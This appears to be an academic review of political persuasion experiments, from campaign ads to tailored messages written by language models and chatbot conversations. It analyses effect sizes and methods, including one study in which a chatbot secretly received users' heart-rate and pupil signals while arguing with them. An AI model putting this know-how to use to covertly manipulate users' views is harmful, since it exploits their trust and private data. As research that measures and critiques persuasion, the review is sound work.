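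Democrats were an exception, moving 0.106 points in the intended direction after pro-Democratic ads and 0.026 points in the opposite direction after pro-Republican ones, though the second movement could be chance. Republicans moved by about the same small amount in response to both kinds. The researchers also estimated separate effects for each ad by party and by whether viewers lived in a battleground state. The standard deviation of the favorability effects was 0.15, three times the average effect, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the effects were all equal. They still call the variation small, because even a group two standard deviations above the average would move only about a third of a point.

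### Larger archives and other media

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed an archive of 146 experiments that campaigns had commissioned from the technology company Swayable. The experiments tested 617 video ads on over 500,000 people, and all the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The researchers had every relevant experiment, including those with disappointing results.

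The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the average was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in races for lower offices. The standard deviations between ads were 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively, or roughly half the average effect. Effects were broadly similar across parties and genders, but independents moved somewhat more than partisans. The smaller 2016 study did not find this difference.

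Campaigns can test several ads and show everyone the best one, without knowing anything about individual voters. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that a typical Senate campaign should spend about 10% to 13% of its media budget on such tests. Judgement is a poor substitute for testing, because hardly any of an ad's features, such as its tone or messenger, predicted its effect consistently from one election to another.

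Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. For each clip, participants either watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received nothing. Reading the transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations in a study of political ads and by 0.14 in a study of clips about COVID-19. Watching the video added 0.08 and 0.11 to these effects, respectively.

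The researchers found that the effects were stable across clips and across groups that differed in age, party, political knowledge and tendency to think analytically. However, the effects they compared across groups were differences between video and text. If text persuaded older people twice as much as younger people, but video added the same amount for both, the effects would still look stable. The study therefore suggests that no group is especially vulnerable to video, but it doesn't show whether all groups are equally easy to persuade.

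### An eight-month campaign

These experiments measure the effect of one ad or a few. A pollster quoted in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach to studying how potato chips affect health by feeding people a single chip. That study instead tested a whole digital advertising campaign. For eight months before the 2020 US election, the left-leaning organization Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, aimed at persuadable voters in five battleground states. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 ad impressions, and the researchers checked official records to see who had voted.

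Average turnout barely changed, falling by an estimated 0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12). But it rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model had classified as leaning towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those classified as leaning towards Trump. Both changes helped the candidate the ads supported, so neither was a backfire.

The evidence for the split is moderate, since its p-value was 0.036 and the researchers made several other subgroup comparisons. They had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of the sample, so they added the model's scores. They also did not know how anyone had voted, so the experiment cannot show whether the two groups' opinions of the candidates moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Even if the estimates are right, hundreds of ads per person changed turnout by less than half a percentage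 point in either group.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (January 2026) argues that this kind of result is easy to miss because campaigns aim different ads at different groups, while research on digital platforms still concentrates on average effects. A null average effect can hide an effect on the people a campaign targeted.

### Conversations with people of the same race, age or gender

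Persuasion might also depend on whether the speaker and listener belong to the same groups. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight experiments with 6,139 participants. In six of them, canvassers went door to door to talk about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans spoke on video calls meant to reduce hostility between the parties. The pairing of speakers and listeners was random or nearly random.

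In a separate survey of campaign practitioners and academics, 80% expected canvassers to be more persuasive when they shared a voter's race. The canvassing conversations moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, and a shared race added only 0.007, with a standard error of 0.028. Broockman and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 0.06, but that is over half the average effect, so a modest advantage remains possible. They could not rule out large gains when canvasser and voter matched on race, gender and age, because only 5% of cases matched on all three.

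These results are about whether a Black voter, for example, responds more to a Black canvasser than to a white one, so they don't show whether Black and white voters are equally persuadable overall.

### Objections from other political scientists

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discussed Coppock's book in writing while he stayed silent. They praised it warmly, and several said it had helped discredit the idea that persuasion often backfires. They were less sure how much of politics the book explains.

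Eunji Kim and John Sides pointed out that most political messages come with cues about who supports what, cues that Coppock deliberately sets aside. James Druckman replied that content can matter even when cues are present. He cited a study by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, who found that partisans were just as receptive to a persuasive message when their party's leader took the opposite position.

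Sides also objected that survey experiments force people to consume information they could ignore elsewhere. Many trends in public opinion are not parallel, and Coppock's own book includes examples of both parallel and diverging trends. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2019 in all 25 groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. On abortion, the two parties held almost identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. Coppock suggests that the public may have heard more arguments for same-sex marriage and more polarizing cues about abortion. People may also have switched parties to fit their views on abortion. These explanations are reasonable, but an experiment that shows both parties the same message cannot test them.

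Diana Mutz asked how the parties could ever reach consensus if they move in parallel. Andrew Little added that the gap could widen if each side sees different information. He also wondered whether more information would bring agreement on the book's issues at all, and noted that theories of learning predict consensus mainly about facts. Coppock concludes only that arguing with the other side is worthwhile because it changes minds a little, and does not predict that the parties will converge.

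Sides then asked whether persuasion still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. He noted that it matters politically whether the larger shift narrows or widens the gap between the parties. The flat-tax op-ed moved Republicans roughly two to three times as far as Democrats, which widened the gap. Coppock responds to such differences by arguing that equal shifts in underlying attitudes can look unequal on a survey scale. That is true, but the scale can also make unequal shifts look equal.

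Druckman and Little did not think the absence of backfire disproves motivated reasoning. Little said that in formal models, motivated reasoning often weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. Druckman noted that Coppock had not measured people's motivations, and that some psychological theories expect persuasion to depend on a person's ability and motivation to think about a message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also did not measure personality, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys. Most of the evidence that messages affect different people similarly therefore concerns traits that surveys routinely record, such as party, age and gender, and other traits may predict susceptibility better.

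Druckman also asked whether effects that look uniform across people might vary with context or dose. The Acronym experiment partly answers this for turnout. Testing whether effects on opinions build up over repeated exposure would require more participants than researchers can realistically recruit.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent replication, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. A journal had accepted the plan before the results were known, which reduces the temptation to search for a publishable difference between groups. Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little by party, even though some of the theories behind the messages predict larger effects in particular groups. None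 of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

Telling people that a speaker is biased against their party can also have similar effects on members of both parties. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, participants who were told this about ChatGPT were persuaded less by it in conversations about economic misconceptions. The reduction did not detectably depend on whether the misconception suited the participant's party or on how much the participant trusted AI to give reliable information.

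Ordinary messages hardly change party loyalty itself. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, confirmed this with survey and field experiments, then asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse. In scenarios that favoured the other party, 12% of partisans said they would switch. People may predict their own behaviour badly, but the answers suggest that a dramatic change of allegiance can be confined to a minority of a party.

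These experiments suggest that when parties and demographic groups receive the same short message, their average opinions usually move in the same direction, and by amounts that differ little in absolute terms. The experiments don't show how people differ within each group. In the 2016 ad experiments, for example, the average rating moved by 0.05 points, but viewers chose one of five ratings, so no individual could move by that amount. If no one moved in the opposite direction, the ads changed the ratings of at most 5% of viewers. Those viewers may have been unusually easy to persuade, or they may have been ordinary viewers who were already wavering between two ratings.

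## Tests of messages tailored to the person

Experiments that show every group the same op-ed can't detect whether the groups would respond best to different messages. Researchers first tested this by matching people to ready-made ads. Since 2023, they have tested it by having language models write a separate message for each reader.

### When tailoring pays

If τᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i, the gain from tailoring is

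E[maxₘ τᵢ(m)] − maxₘ E[τᵢ(m)].

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, and the second is the average effect of the best single message.

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups and the sender has two messages. If both messages move the first group 1 point and the second group 5 points, the average is 3 points with or without tailoring, but a sender who targets only the second group gets 5 points per recipient. If each group moves 5 points with its own message and 1 point with the other group's, tailoring raises the average from 3 to 5. If everyone moves 3 points with either message, neither tailoring nor targeting helps.

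With two messages, the formula simplifies to ½(E|D| − |E[D]|), where D is how much further a person moves with the first message than with the second. If D is positive for everyone, the two terms cancel and the gain is zero.

The formula never gives a negative gain, but real tailoring can do worse than the best general message when senders guess wrong about what will persuade someone. Nobody can observe τᵢ(m), so senders rely on average effects among people who share some trait, or on a language model's prediction of what such people find convincing. A null result may therefore mean that the same message works best for everyone, or that the sender couldn't tell which message works best for whom.

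### Matching people to ready-made ads

In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested tailoring with video ads for two policies, an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) and a universal basic income. According to MIT News, over 23,000 people took part in the first phase, in which some received only basic information about a policy and the others each watched one of many ads for it. A machine-learning model used their answers to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

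A second phase tested those predictions on over 5,000 people. Except for a control group, each person saw the ad that had done best overall in the first phase, an ad picked at random, or the ad the model had picked for someone with their traits.

The ads the model chose were about 70% more effective than the single best ad. That is a large relative gain, but if the best ad moved opinion by 3 points, for example, the model's choices would add only about 2 points more.

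Matching ads to a single trait, such as party, worked as well as matching them to as many as four. The first trait may account for most of the differences in which ad works best. Using more traits also leaves less data about each kind of person, which may be another reason. If 10,000 people test 20 ads, 500 watch each one. Splitting those 500 by one trait with two values leaves 250 in each group, and splitting them by four such traits leaves about 31. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of a group's average rises from 1.9 points to 5.4, which is probably larger than most real differences between ads. A model can reduce this error by pooling similar groups, but it then treats their members as more alike.

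The advantage also differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that the sets of ads differed. One set may include an ad that works best on nearly everyone, so tailoring adds little or nothing, while in another set different ads may work best on Democrats and Republicans. The 70% figure therefore applies to the particular ads and policies tested, not to tailoring in general.

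*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reports a similar test, run on 28 October 2020, days before the US presidential election, with five of Donald Trump's ads against Joe Biden. The first 1,416 people saw a randomly chosen ad. A model trained on their answers then chose an ad for each of the next 845. Among the 586 people who favoured neither party and had not yet voted, the ads the model chose raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1. They had no clear effect on partisans or on the average across everyone.

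This experiment compared tailored ads with a randomly chosen ad, which is a much easier test than comparing them with the best single ad. If message X moved everyone by 5 points and message Y moved everyone by 1, a system that sent everyone X would beat random assignment by 2 points without using any information about individuals. Jacobs-Harukawa anticipated this problem and picked ads that seemed about equally strong overall. A breakdown of the result attributes 98% of the effect on unaligned voters to better matching of ads to people, and almost none of it to showing the stronger ads more often.

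The size of the effect is harder to believe. In the 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran in 2016, seeing a campaign ad at all moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 points, a tenth of the effect reported here for choosing the right ad. Jacobs-Harukawa tested three outcomes in each of three party groups, and two of the nine results were significant. When the analysis included people who had already voted, the effect on dislike fell to 5.4 points and was no longer significant under other ways of coding the answers. The result is a reason to test unaligned voters again with a larger sample, but it is a poor guide to how much a campaign would gain.

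### Messages that a language model writes for one reader

A campaign that uses ready-made ads can tailor its message only by choosing among ads it has already filmed. A language model can write a new message for each person within seconds, and in early 2024 two teams reported that this kind of tailoring worked.

Most tailored messages rest on the idea that people find a message more relevant if it fits their personality, motives or identity (*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, 2026). Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested this with openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for novelty. UK participants rated how persuasive they found ten political ads on a scale from 1 to 5. In two studies with real Facebook ads, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for each standard deviation of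 mismatch between the ad and the reader's personality. When language models rewrote the ads to suit more open or less open readers, the effect was 0.03 with ChatGPT and a non-significant 0.01 with the older GPT-3.

Simchon and colleagues accept that these effects are small but argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But people count as persuaded in the simulation if they rate the ad above the midpoint of the scale, and someone can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their mind. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to such ads, and the matched ads kept an advantage.

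*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, an average of about 255 each. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential than unpersonalized ones. The messages covered consumer products and politics, and included appeals for climate action reworded around values such as fairness or loyalty.

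Later that year, Hackenburg and Margetts found no such advantage in a much larger experiment. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. They gave GPT-4 between one and nine of these facts for some readers and none for others. A third set of readers got messages tailored to false details. The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with a control group that read nothing.

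| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untailored | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, though chance could explain the difference (P = 0.226). The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly a 3.6-point loss to a 0.9-point gain. This is good evidence that tailoring with this model and these facts doesn't add more than about a point. On China and NATO, tailoring made the messages significantly less persuasive. Tailoring with nine facts worked no better than tailoring with one.

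Hackenburg and Margetts found that people aged 46 or older responded more to the tailored messages than younger people did, but found no such difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. With six independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time, so the age difference needs replication.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their null result. The best arguments on these issues may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have inaccurately represented what particular groups believe. Or it may have written for a stereotype, as if all Democrats, for example, held the most common Democratic view. Replying to a critical letter in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not show that AI cannot make personalization work. They expected better models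 or other methods to find advantages that their study had not.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view on immigration or on politics in schools, using either a general message or one based on the person's demographic details, party and ideology. Both kinds of message moved opinions by similar amounts, and effects across all the strategies in the study averaged about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The researchers calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points. They would probably have noticed a 70% advantage like the one in the ad study, or around 2 points here, but could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

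To compare the general and tailored messages, the researchers also had a language model summarize each message's main argument in a sentence. The two sets of summaries overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had changed the presentation but mostly made the same case, so the experiment could not show what would happen if different people received different arguments.

### Conversations with and without personal data

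The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people each debated another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned the question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and the side to argue. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

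When GPT-4 had data about the participants, the odds that they agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than when they faced a human without the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. When human opponents had the data, the odds were 15.7% lower than when they did not, but this difference was also not significant.

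A personalized chatbot could beat humans for reasons other than personalization, so the relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The correct figure is P = 0.07, for an estimated 48.7% increase in the odds (confidence interval −2.9% to 127.6%). They now say that the comparison alone cannot establish an advantage for personalization. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

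The researchers told each person which side of the debate to argue, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to end up more convinced of that side. Part of the personalized chatbot's effect was to counteract this drift. Its advantage was clear on questions where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where opinions were strong.

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, they added the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they further trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic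 and political facts about the person. In the third, they used the same data to train a reward model, which scored possible replies so that the system could send the one predicted to be most persuasive.

Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a relative gain of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

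The paper takes the small gain as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. That is reasonable but goes a little too far, because the 0.43-point gain is only what these models achieved with these data. Better guesses about what persuades each person could only increase it. The untailored chatbots also learned about their users during the conversations, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes and gave people the chance to explain what they thought and why. The experiment therefore measured only the value of having such information in advance, which is less than its full value.

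### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tailored message was compared with. In the earlier example, each group moves 5 points with its own message and 1 with the other's. Suppose a third message moves both groups by 5. Matched messages still beat mismatched ones by 4 points, but tailoring gains nothing over the third message. Simchon and colleagues mostly compared better matches with worse ones. That comparison can be misleading, as in the NATO results of Hackenburg and Margetts, where messages tailored to a person's real details beat those tailored to false details by almost 5 points but still did worse than the untailored message.

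The tests also measure different outcomes. Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are easier to shift than opinions, and only moderately predict them. Simchon and colleagues defend using these ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves over 80% of the variation in attitudes unexplained.

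A third difference is what the sender knew about the person. Age, gender and party are poor guides to what convinces a particular person. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's view that tailoring to a trait should not help if the person attaches no importance to it, and that personality or moral values are a better basis. This would explain why personality-matched messages have done better than demographic ones. But the positive studies also used easier comparisons and outcomes, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to what the sender knew.

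Knowing how people responded to messages may matter more than knowing their traits. Tappin and colleagues trained a model on the reactions of thousands of viewers, whereas the messages in the GPT-4 experiments relied on GPT-4's predictions of what someone with certain traits would like. Human campaigners also guess badly. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, highly political staffers mistake what works on them for what works on older, less political swing voters.

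The length of the argument could also affect how much tailoring helps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. It therefore had to choose one argument, and knowing the listener may have helped it choose. A chatbot that makes 20 factual claims in nine minutes can include arguments that suit different listeners. This explanation would fit both results, but nobody has tested it.

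Small samples account for some of the remaining differences between studies' results. If a rating taken beforehand reduces the unexplained standard deviation to 15 points, an experiment would need about 19,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Most studies of tailoring have had a few hundred per arm, so those that find a significant gain will tend to exaggerate it. Pooling past studies does not yet solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared language models with human persuaders using 12 estimates, but only one came from a personalized condition, in the debates of Salvi and colleagues.

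Tailoring a short political exchange with information a survey can collect therefore most likely adds around half a point. Yazan and colleagues note another result that fits this estimate. Lin and colleagues compared their personalized election chatbot with an untailored one and found no significant difference.

### Heartbeats and hobbies

Two experiments from 2026 used more than the usual demographic facts. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each wore a virtual reality headset during four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these conversations, the headset sent the model measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Participants learned of this only after the second conversation.

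While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, people shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale with the signals than without them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without.

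These differences are large, but the experiment cannot show that access to users' bodily signals caused them. When the model received the signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. Otherwise it received neither. It also asked fewer questions with the signals on. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, against 92% with the signals off. A chatbot that asserts more and asks less might be more persuasive regardless of who the user is. A fairer control would send the model someone else's heartbeat, as Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false details about its readers.

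If the effect is real, this tailoring would differ from the other kinds because a person's pulse, unlike their age, changes during a conversation. The best message could therefore change from one minute to the next, and experiments that compare groups of people would miss the gain from adjusting it.

Yazan and colleagues studied a kind of tailoring closer to the memory features of commercial chatbots, which store facts about users and adapt answers to them. They asked 407 people in the UK about their work or studies and their hobbies. The participants then read an expert recommendation on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half of the participants, the chatbot explained its points through analogies to their background, and for half it used a warm tone with praise and emojis.

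The chatbot persuaded people most when it neither referred to their backgrounds nor used a warm tone. When its tone was neutral, referring to people's backgrounds reduced its effect on their confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. When it combined these references with a warm tone, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. The version made little difference to people's decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

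This is evidence against one clumsy form of tailoring. The chatbot announced that it was basing its explanation on the person's background, and the analogies added about 21 words that had nothing to do with flood barriers. Everyone got the same arguments. A chatbot that quietly used what it remembered to choose a different argument could do better, but the experiment did not test that.

### Private history and other gaps

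The most detailed personal data in any of these experiments were survey answers, a written explanation of an opinion and a few minutes of pulse and pupil readings. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may have told it about a divorce, a debt or a fear of illness. The chatbot may also have a record of which arguments they accepted and which they dismissed. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, points out in the MIT News account that Facebook can get better at matching product ads to people because it learns who bought what, while political campaigns rarely learn whom an ad convinced. A chatbot with a long memory would have feedback like Facebook's, but no one has tested whether it could use that history to persuade its user.

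A direct test would recruit long-term users and ask a model to argue for the same claim with access to each user's own history, another user's history or none. Researchers would need the condition with another user's history to tell whether the personal details helped or the model simply writes differently when it has a long file to read. The test should also include a general message that has already persuaded people in trials. Privacy is an obstacle, and people willing to share months of private conversations may not be typical users.

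Researchers also have not tested tailoring that continues for weeks, with a model adjusting its approach after each conversation. Each experiment above measured the effect of a single session, which in the headset study included four short conversations.

The published averages also don't show whether tailoring helps everyone a little or a few people a lot. The average gain of 0.43 points from personal data in the *Science* experiments could have come from fewer than 1 participant in 100 moving an extra 50 points.

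## Experiments with AI conversations and which participants move more

Conversations with chatbots can shift opinions further than campaign ads do, and larger effects make it easier to see which participants move more. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland.

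### Three elections

Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, and how likely they were to vote. They then named the issue that mattered most to them and explained why, though half of the Americans chose a personal quality such as integrity instead. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot would promote, and usually gave it the participant's answers. After three rounds of written conversation, the participant rated the candidates again. The chatbots also urged their candidate's supporters to vote.

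| Election | Participants | Gap in preference between people who met opposing chatbots (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) |

The Canadian and Polish figures cover only the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked to the standard chatbot. The others talked to altered versions. None of the election experiments had a neutral control group, so each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing sides. In Canada, for example, ratings moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after a conversation with the chatbot that supported him, and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after one with the other chatbot.

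According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on guard. But Lin and colleagues report that the researchers told American participants the AI was neutral and non-judgemental.

Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The voting intentions of at least 3 people in 100 must therefore have depended on which chatbot they talked to.

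### Supporters and opponents

Shifts in vote choice did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters. After conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. The estimated difference in this shift between the two groups was −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to 1.7. The groups could therefore have shifted equally, or one could have shifted nearly three times as far as the other.

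Changes in candidate preference came mostly from people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes voters in all three countries moving towards the candidate they had liked less. Lin and colleagues suggest that in the United States, the chatbots won votes both by improving opponents' views of the promoted candidate and by making supporters more likely to vote. Supporters and opponents could therefore show similar shifts in vote choice without being equally easy to persuade.

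Supporters of the chatbot's candidate shifted their preferences less than opponents partly because they had less room on the rating scale to move towards that candidate. People who give an extreme rating also tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them in between. This drift, called regression to the mean, moves opponents towards the chatbot's candidate and supporters away, so a before-and-after comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

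The same drift may explain an apparent backfire in Poland. Karol Nawrocki's own supporters became 3.3 points less favourable to him after talking to a chatbot that supported him without using facts. Lin and colleagues say the chatbot caused this, but that is uncertain without a control group. Stated chances of voting also fell among people who began at 100%, and Lin and colleagues attribute that fall to regression to the mean.

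In the United States, similar people who talked to opposing chatbots ended up about 3.7 points apart if they started one standard deviation towards Trump on the preference scale, and 2.1 points apart if they started one standard deviation towards Harris. The difference between these two gaps was statistically significant but small. Initial preference did not significantly change the size of the gap in Canada or Poland.

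A scale's upper limit can also make less committed voters look more susceptible. Among Harris supporters who had put their chance of voting below 100%, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Among those who had already said 100%, the gap was only 0.5 points. The second group may have been harder to influence, but their answers could not go any higher, so it is impossible to tell from these data.

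### Trust in AI and age

Lin and colleagues also fitted causal forests to find which of many traits predicted the size of the effect. In Canada, the most important of 19 traits was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more showed larger effects. In Poland, the most important trait was age, and older people showed smaller effects.

"Importance" here measures how often the forest used a trait to divide people, with earlier and later divisions weighted differently. A trait can therefore rank first without making much difference to the effect. To show whether the effect grows or shrinks as a trait such as trust increases, the researchers varied one trait at a time, held the others at their medians, and graphed the average effect. The graphs show differences of degree and do not identify a separate class of susceptible people.

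The analyses were exploratory: the researchers had not committed to them before seeing the data. A forest ranks traits even when the differences between them are mostly noise, so an exploratory ranking needs a new test before anyone can rely on it. One referee in the journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, complained that a draft presented the forests as confirmatory, and the published supplement labels them exploratory.

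The samples were also small for comparing subgroups. If the 766 Canadians who talked with the standard chatbot were split into equal groups with high and low trust, the difference between the two groups' effects would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. That difference would need to exceed 5 points, half the average effect, to be statistically significant. The forest was fitted to even less data, because the researchers held back part of the sample for testing.

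### Removing personalization in Poland

The researchers gave one Polish version of the chatbot no information about the participant and instructed it not to adapt its content or tone to what the person wrote. This removed more tailoring than the 76,977-person study did, because the untailored chatbots in that study could still respond to what people told them.

The gap between opposing chatbots was 9.9 points with personalization and 8.4 without it. That difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the effect of removing personalization runs from a 6.0-point decrease in the gap to a 2.9-point increase, so personalization may have supplied over half of the effect or none of it. Facts mattered more clearly, since the gap fell to 2.2 points when the researchers told the chatbot not to use them.

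The average may also combine opposite effects in two groups. In the same regression, personalization widened the gap by about 6 points among people who leaned towards Nawrocki and narrowed it by about 3 among people who leaned equally far towards his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski. This result needs replication, because it was barely significant (p = 0.046) and was one of 25 that the researchers tested for candidate preference in Poland.

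### Strong opinions about psychedelics

Lin and colleagues handled ceiling effects better in a study of a Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their initial support on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong opponents, who began below 20, talked to either a chatbot that argued for legalization or a control chatbot. Strong supporters, who began above 80, talked to either one that argued against it or a control. Both groups therefore had plenty of room to move toward the position the persuasive chatbot argued for.

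The people with the most extreme opinions were not always the hardest to persuade. The 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalization compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7), and the 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it (2.3 to 8.9). Among the 193 people in between, those who talked to opposing chatbots ended up 22.7 points apart, or about 11 points of movement each way if the two chatbots were equally persuasive.

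The difference between strong opponents and strong supporters was 9.3 points (standard error 4.7), almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. On a related question about legalizing psychedelics, the difference was 12.0 points (standard error 4.6). The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because only 50 of the strong opponents heard the case for legalization.

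It is also unclear whether the difference comes from the people or the arguments, because strong opponents heard only the case for legalization and strong supporters heard only the case against it. The case for legalization may have been better or less familiar.

The standard errors imply that final ratings varied around the predicted values with a standard deviation of roughly 22 points among strong opponents and 12 among strong supporters. The opponents all started within 20 points of each other, so some must have changed their answers much more than others. Some of that variation may come from careless answering, and the published estimates do not show how much the chatbot caused.

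### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The effects of chatbots on false beliefs also differ in size from person to person. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it, responding to the reasons each person had given, in a conversation that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

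Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect had not declined significantly after two months. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so the chatbot moved at least a quarter of believers below the midpoint. Some of them may have abandoned a firm conviction, but a uniform drop of 17 points would also have put anyone who started between 50 and 67 below the midpoint.

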